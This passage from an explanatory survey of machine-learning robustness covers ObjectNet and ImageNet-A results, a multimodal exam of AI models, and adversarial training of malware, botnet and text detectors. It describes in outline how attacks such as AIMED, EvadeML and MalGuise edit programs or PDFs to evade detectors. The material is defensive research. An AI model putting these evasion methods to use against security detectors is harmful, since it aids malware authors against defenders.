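Barbu and colleagues tested classifiers, which don't draw boxes around objects, but called them "object detectors". *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the test because a classifier had to give one label to a scene that might contain many objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ObjectNet's pictures are more cluttered than ImageNet's, and recommends scoring that allows several correct labels per picture. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from clutter, which Barbu and colleagues didn't control. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) supplies boxes for the objects in the shared classes, so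 developers can test real detectors on them.

Because each picture comes with its room, angle and rotation, ObjectNet should make causes easier to find. Barbu and colleagues report a gap between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for the room, 15 for the camera angle and 20 for the rotation. However, they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, and this produces a gap even if the setting has no effect. Suppose a class has 40 photographs from each of the four rooms, and a network has the same 29% chance of being right in every room. The expected gap between the best and worst rooms is then

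$$2.06\times\sqrt{\frac{0.29\times0.71}{40}}\approx 0.15$$

The square root is the standard error for one room, and 2.06 is the average distance, in standard errors, between the highest and lowest of four random results. Chance alone could therefore explain a gap of about 15 points, the same as the gap reported for rooms. It would be fairer to check whether the same room, such as the kitchen, has more failures across many classes.

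Training on ObjectNet's pictures helped more than training on ImageNet-A's. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, and accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. They consider this a small gain, because eight pictures per class had added about 37 points on other datasets. Other developers can't repeat the repair, because ObjectNet's licence permits only testing.

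### Where did the later gains come from?

By 2025, the best models classified most images in both sets correctly. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to match pictures with captions. These models classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. The table compares three sizes of their model with an older classifier and with SigLIP 2, a similar model. The ObjectNet scores are for the classes shared with ImageNet.

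| Model | Weights in the image network | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.06 billion | 6.1% | 29% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The top score on ImageNet-A is slightly above a rough estimate of how people would score. Model size explains only part of the rise in scores, because the larger models also received more detailed images.

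Most of the improvement seems to come from general training. The largest model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then on 22 million captioned videos. Training on the videos added 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and 1.1 on ObjectNet, although nobody had chosen them to fix these failures. In smaller experiments with a fixed set of pictures, heavier cropping and changes of brightness and colour raised the ObjectNet score by 2.4 points.

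The test sets influenced the training indirectly, because Bolya and colleagues developed their method while tracking average accuracy on six of them, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Collected failures can thus help a developer choose between training methods without revealing what is wrong with any of them, though choosing this way probably inflates the final scores slightly. ImageNet-A's photographs also came from public websites, so some may be among the billions of training pictures.

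General training has helped detectors too. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large image model trained without labels. The researchers left its weights unchanged and trained a small detector on top. On ordinary COCO pictures, the detector scored 66.1 mAP, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier detector in the comparison. On COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual forms and conditions, such as sketches and bad weather, it led 66.4 to 64.0.

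Improving a model on one dataset can make it worse on difficult photographs. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) tested this with CLIP, an earlier model that matches pictures with text. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy from 50.1% to 36.6%. Three other fine-tuning methods kept ImageNet-A accuracy between 47.6% and 48.5%. All of these models scored 0% on ImageNet-A under adversarial attack, so handling difficult photographs evidently doesn't protect a model from deliberate perturbations.

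### Why wrong labels collect among the failures

Real photographs need no check for realism, but their labels still need checking. If a picture has the wrong label, a model that recognises the object will appear to fail. Let $q$ be the share of pictures with wrong labels and $e$ the model's error rate on the rest. If the model disagrees with every wrong label, the share of its apparent failures that are really label errors is

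$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,e}$$

If 1% of the labels are wrong and the model has a 5% error rate, label errors make up 17% of the failures. If the model improves to a 1% error rate, label errors make up half. Collecting failures therefore takes more checking as models get better.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests AI models on questions about text and pictures. They wrote questions that should be easy for people, and kept only those that at least one model on a panel got wrong at least once in four tries. They also wrote close variants of each question they kept. A question and its variants stayed in the exam as a group only if at least three out of four people answered the original question correctly, which left 251 groups. A further audit removed 115 of those groups, nearly half, for problems such as ambiguous wording,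 wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

### What did the exam reveal?

The final exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so the exam mostly measures failures that carry over to newer models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered all four questions correctly four times each in only 86% of groups.

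Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model classified the errors, and a second model put the visual share at 72%. Many visual errors are to be expected because 58% of the questions include pictures, but the figures imply that models got picture questions wrong about twice as often as text questions, or more.

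When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its success rate on whole groups of mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its rate on groups of vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A developer who wants fewer visual errors should therefore work on perception before adding more reasoning. The result may not apply to photographs, because Gemini generated most of the pictures.

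The exam is less helpful with individual faults. Each question tests one named skill, such as counting, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its group. In one group of four questions on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models answered it wrong 78 times out of 108, compared with 11 times out of 324 for the other three combined. Collecting more pictures that test "spatial reasoning" could easily miss whatever made that question difficult. Comparing it with the other three would be a better start, because the four differ in only a few details.

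## Do unrealistic attacks prepare malware, botnet and text detectors for realistic ones?

Training on unrealistic attacks sometimes prepares detectors for realistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on attacks that take little compute but ignore how real programs, network traffic and sentences work. They then tested the detectors on realistic attacks, much as Jain and colleagues took an object detector trained on pixel attacks and tested it on turned and reshaped cars. A realistic malware file doesn't have to look natural, but it must still run. The training fully protected botnet detectors, partly protected text classifiers and did almost nothing for a malware detector.

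### Feature space and problem space

A malware detector usually receives a list of numbers that describe a program, such as its size and which system functions it uses. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of possible lists the feature space. The problem space contains the objects themselves, such as programs, documents or images. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its list of features, $x=\varphi(z)$.

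For photographs the difference hardly matters, because an attacker can set each pixel value independently and save the result as an image. For other objects, a list of features may describe something that cannot exist. Suppose a program detects botnets (networks of hijacked computers) using the number of connections, the average bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections averaging 200 bytes must total 2,000 bytes. If PGD lowers the total to 1,500 and leaves the other two numbers unchanged, no real traffic could match the result.

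A problem-space attack changes the object itself. Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on it:

- The attacker must be able to make the change.
- The object must keep its function or meaning.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints usually alters other features too. If the attacker wants the change $\delta$, the modified object $T(z)$ has the features

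$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side-effect features. An added function, for example, may need supporting code that the detector also measures. The attacker usually can't calculate $\eta$ in advance, so realistic attacks often rely on slow trial and error.

There is still a theoretical reason to hope that cheap attacks are enough. Let $\Delta(x)$ be all the feature lists that the cheap attack may produce from $x$, and $R(x)$ those that a realistic attack can produce. Then

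$$R(x)\subseteq\Delta(x)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\max_{x'\in R(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}L(\theta,x',y)$$

If the set $\Delta$ of changes the unrealistic attack can make includes every realistic change, a detector that withstands all of $\Delta$ also withstands the realistic changes. There is no such guarantee if some realistic changes lie outside $\Delta$. Training may also fail to make the detector withstand every change in $\Delta$.

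### Three tests of cheap training

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters in influential words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. People do make typing errors, so "unrealistic" describes DeepWordBug only loosely, but its changes are easier to catch.

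For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD, which takes little compute, and the realistic one was FENCE, which adjusts related features together so that the totals still add up. None of the PGD examples satisfied the known rules for network traffic, while all of FENCE's did.

The malware detector was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a Windows program is malicious. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program and runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check that it still works. The researchers also tried three attacks that need less computation: PGD, a search method called MoEvA2 that preserves known relationships between features, and MoEvA2 without that constraint. They used each attack to make adversarial examples from the same 1,500 malicious programs.

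The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each model classified correctly.

| Task and realistic attack | No extra training | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
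| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

The realistic training for text used TextFooler, so none of the text models had been trained on PWWS. Training on unrealistic attacks achieved between a third and just over half of the gain from realistic training against PWWS, and between an eighth and a third against TextFooler.

Adding more unrealistic examples didn't close the gap. Quadrupling their number made no lasting difference for text detection or for malware detection, where the number rose from 1,500 to 6,000.

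The perfect botnet scores warrant some caution, because a detector could also reach 100% by labelling almost everything as botnet traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues report AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random botnet example above a random normal one. AUC barely changed after PGD training, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector raises at the threshold in use. For Rbot, AUC was only 63.5%, where guessing gives 50%. An Android malware competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) avoids this problem by testing robustness only for detectors that flag at most 1% of harmless apps. The competition also scores feature-space and problem-space robustness on separate tracks.

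### Why did the results differ?

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the cheap and realistic examples in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks move an input in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. "Aggressiveness" measures how far an attack moves it:

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $\hat x$ is the adversarial example, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly assigns to the attacker's target class.

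| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Botnet | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that cheap examples help when they go in the same direction as realistic ones, go about as far, and change the same features. This explains why malware was different. (A few extreme cases probably inflate its average of 42.26, since the paper also gives a standard deviation of 629, apparently printed in the wrong row.)

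The two measures don't explain why training worked better for botnets than for text. The unrealistic and realistic attacks were about as similar in direction for text as for botnets, and they were closer in aggressiveness for text. The researchers' other findings are more helpful. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so training on DeepWordBug left many kinds of change uncovered. In the botnet data the researchers examined, PGD and FENCE both relied most on the same feature, a count of bytes sent through one port.

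All three results also fit the containment condition. PGD and FENCE had the same limit on the total size of a change, but FENCE also had to obey extra rules, so PGD could in principle have made any change that FENCE made. Changing letters at random doesn't normally produce synonyms. AIMED's largest changes to the malware features were much larger than any of PGD's.

Another weakness of the malware test is that the researchers made the PGD examples on a separate neural network, because PGD needs a gradient and a random forest doesn't have one. That can't fully explain why the PGD examples didn't help, because MoEvA2 needs no gradient and its examples didn't help either. MoEvA2 followed the known rules but changed only features related to byte frequencies, whereas AIMED also changed many others. Following the rules of the domain is therefore not enough if the attack tries only a small part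 of the changes they allow.

Training on PGD's unrealistic examples would have saved the most time on malware, but there it failed to prepare the detector for realistic attacks. PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while the realistic attack AIMED took 45 seconds, or about 19 hours for 1,500 examples. For botnets, where training with PGD worked, PGD was only eight times faster than the realistic attack FENCE.

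### Features that an attacker has to keep

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that the result can also depend on the detector's features. They tested four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost use the way a document's parts are connected. Two versions of PDFRate use the document's content and details such as its size, recorded either as numbers (PDFRate-R) or only as present or absent (PDFRate-B).

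The realistic attack, EvadeML, edits a malicious PDF and checks in a sandbox that it still does harm. The cheap attack changes the features directly to minimise

$$f(x)+\lambda\,\|x-x_M\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's score for maliciousness, $x_M$ holds the original file's features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. Tong and colleagues attacked each detector, added the successful examples to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process.

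They also tried a version of the unrealistic attack that had to leave "conserved features" alone, which are features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the file's malicious function. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to fool the detector.

| Detector | Original | Cheap attack | Cheap attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
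|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Ordinary feature-space training was enough for PDFRate-R but not for the detectors based on document structure. Holding a few conserved features fixed removed most or all of the difference. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features are conserved.

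One likely reason is that the unrestricted attack produces mislabeled training examples. If a malicious file needs a script to do harm, changing "contains a script" from yes to no makes the features describe a harmless file, but training still labels it malicious. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem when a perturbation turned one digit into another. Mislabeling would also explain why detectors trained with the conserved features fixed did better on ordinary files than those trained without this limit.

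Statistics alone didn't identify the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to select eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to fool. Some features predict malware well only because attackers are careless. For example, attackers may leave out the author's name, which they can easily correct. Ilyas and colleagues would call such features useful but not robust.

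A detector also needs more than its conserved features. A version of SL2013 that used only those eight features withstood every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files while wrongly flagging 4% of harmless ones. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) likewise argues that the feature mapping should be part of the solution, because the experts who write it have knowledge of how programs work that a general-purpose classifier lacks.

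### Can realistic training be too narrow?

Training on one realistic attack may not protect a detector against another. Tong and colleagues tested their EvadeML-trained detectors on MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, and it evaded most of them every time. It never evaded the detectors trained in feature space with the conserved features fixed. The comparison slightly favours feature-space training, because they ran MalGAN on lists of features and didn't build the PDF files.

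However, they found a similar difference with real files. They designed an attack that exploits a fault in how PDFRate extracts features, including the conserved ones. The EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate-R withstood only 30% of these attacks, while the version trained on the attack that takes less computation withstood all of them.

The choice of realistic attack also matters for Android apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared their new attack with an older one that could make the same changes to an app but chose among them differently. Training the detector on the new attack reduced the success rate of both to below 17%, while training it on the older attack left it more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the training hadn't included.

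*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the pixel debate. Its detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a ResNet, so PGD perturbs pixels. The paper compares PGD with MalGuise, which changes the program while preserving what it does. The detector learns from older malware and adapts each month to a small set of newer samples. The table gives averages over five monthly updates.

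| Trained on | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD on old and new samples | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on new samples | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and new samples | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

PGD training gave little or no protection against MalGuise. The small drop from 12.9% to 10.2% could be chance, since results varied widely between months and the other five PGD-trained versions scored between 11.6% and 15.0%. MalGuise training gave no protection against PGD. PGD makes small changes to every pixel, whereas MalGuise changes a few places, probably by much more than 8 levels, so training on one does not prepare a detector for the other.

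The last row also shows that realistic examples can damage a detector. After training on altered versions of both old and new malware, the detector caught less than half as much unaltered malware as before. Li and colleagues suggest that changes made to one program don't carry over well to others, so the altered old samples no longer represented any malware the detector would encounter.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) likewise reports that training on gradient attacks did little against problem-space attackers, because the perturbations often correspond to changes an attacker can't make or has no reason to make. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that even valid changes to a program may be irrelevant to the detector, and that adversarial training protects only against the patterns it includes. Some attacks are also less realistic than their designers believed. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that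 many earlier Android attacks produced apps that failed to build or no longer worked properly.

### Rules that people can check

With text, people can read the examples and judge whether they expose a real fault. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used this to turn separate errors into general descriptions. They tested one model that answers questions about pictures and another that judges whether film reviews are positive. Their method works as follows:

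1. Rephrase a sentence by translating it into other languages and back, and keep the versions that change a correct answer into a wrong one.
2. Turn each change into a search-and-replace rule, such as "What" plus a noun becoming "Which" plus the same noun.
3. Remove rules that often change the meaning.
4. Select a small set of rules that causes many different errors.
5. Ask people which rules describe real bugs.

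For steps 1 and 3, they score how well a new sentence $x'$ preserves the meaning of $x$:

$$S(x,x')=\min\!\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

$P(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the translation models turn $x$ into $x'$. Dividing it by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores comparable between sentences. A rule passes step 3 if at least 90% of the sentences it produces score above a set threshold.

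The "Which" rule changed 3.9% of the picture model's correct answers into wrong ones. The cause was easy to find, because none of the training questions began with "Which". Critics want adversarial examples to allow this kind of diagnosis.

People still had to reject bad rules. Twenty-six students, graduates and professors with training in the field each reviewed 20 rules per task. On average, they accepted 17.3 for film reviews but only 8.7 for picture questions. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which can change a question's meaning or make it meaningless. The accepted rules changed 14.2% of correct answers on picture questions and 10.9% on reviews. Rules the same people wrote themselves changed only about 3% and took them longer.

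Ribeiro and colleagues then kept only the rules that at least 20 people had accepted, which were four for questions about pictures and 16 for reviews. They applied these rules to the training data and retrained the models.

| Model | Errors on sentences changed by the rules | Errors on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 12.6% → 1.4% | 44.4% → 45.7% |
| Film reviews | 12.6% → 3.4% | 22.1% → 21.3% |

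The changes on ordinary sentences were small enough to be due to chance. The repair clearly worked on new sentences, but the test used the same rules as the training, so it doesn't show whether the models could handle other ways of rephrasing. The study also didn't train a model on nonsensical changes for comparison.

Automatic checks alone can't show that a text is realistic. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine word-based attacks, and recognised 60.3% of the adversarial ones as altered by a computer. The synonym attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues treat as realistic may therefore look odd to readers.

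A readable phrase can also change the correct answer. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for sensible three-word phrases that fool a film-review classifier when placed before any review. Phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality" reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%, and retraining raised it to 48%. But this phrase is praise, so a person might reasonably find the combined text less negative.

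### When are cheap examples good enough?

Unrealistic examples are a reasonable substitute for realistic ones if the unrealistic attack can make every change that a realistic attacker can make and leaves alone whatever the attacker has to preserve. The botnet attacks were designed to meet the first condition. Tong and colleagues met the second by holding a handful of features constant. Side effects make the first condition hard to verify for most programs, so a developer usually has to test whether it holds.

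The test needs only a small set of realistic examples. At AIMED's speed, generating 200 would take about two and a half hours. The developer can train the detector on a small batch of unrealistic examples and measure whether its accuracy on the realistic ones rises. If accuracy doesn't rise, Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that a larger batch won't help. If it does, the developer should also count false alarms at the threshold the detector will use, and test it against a second realistic attack that wasn't used in training.
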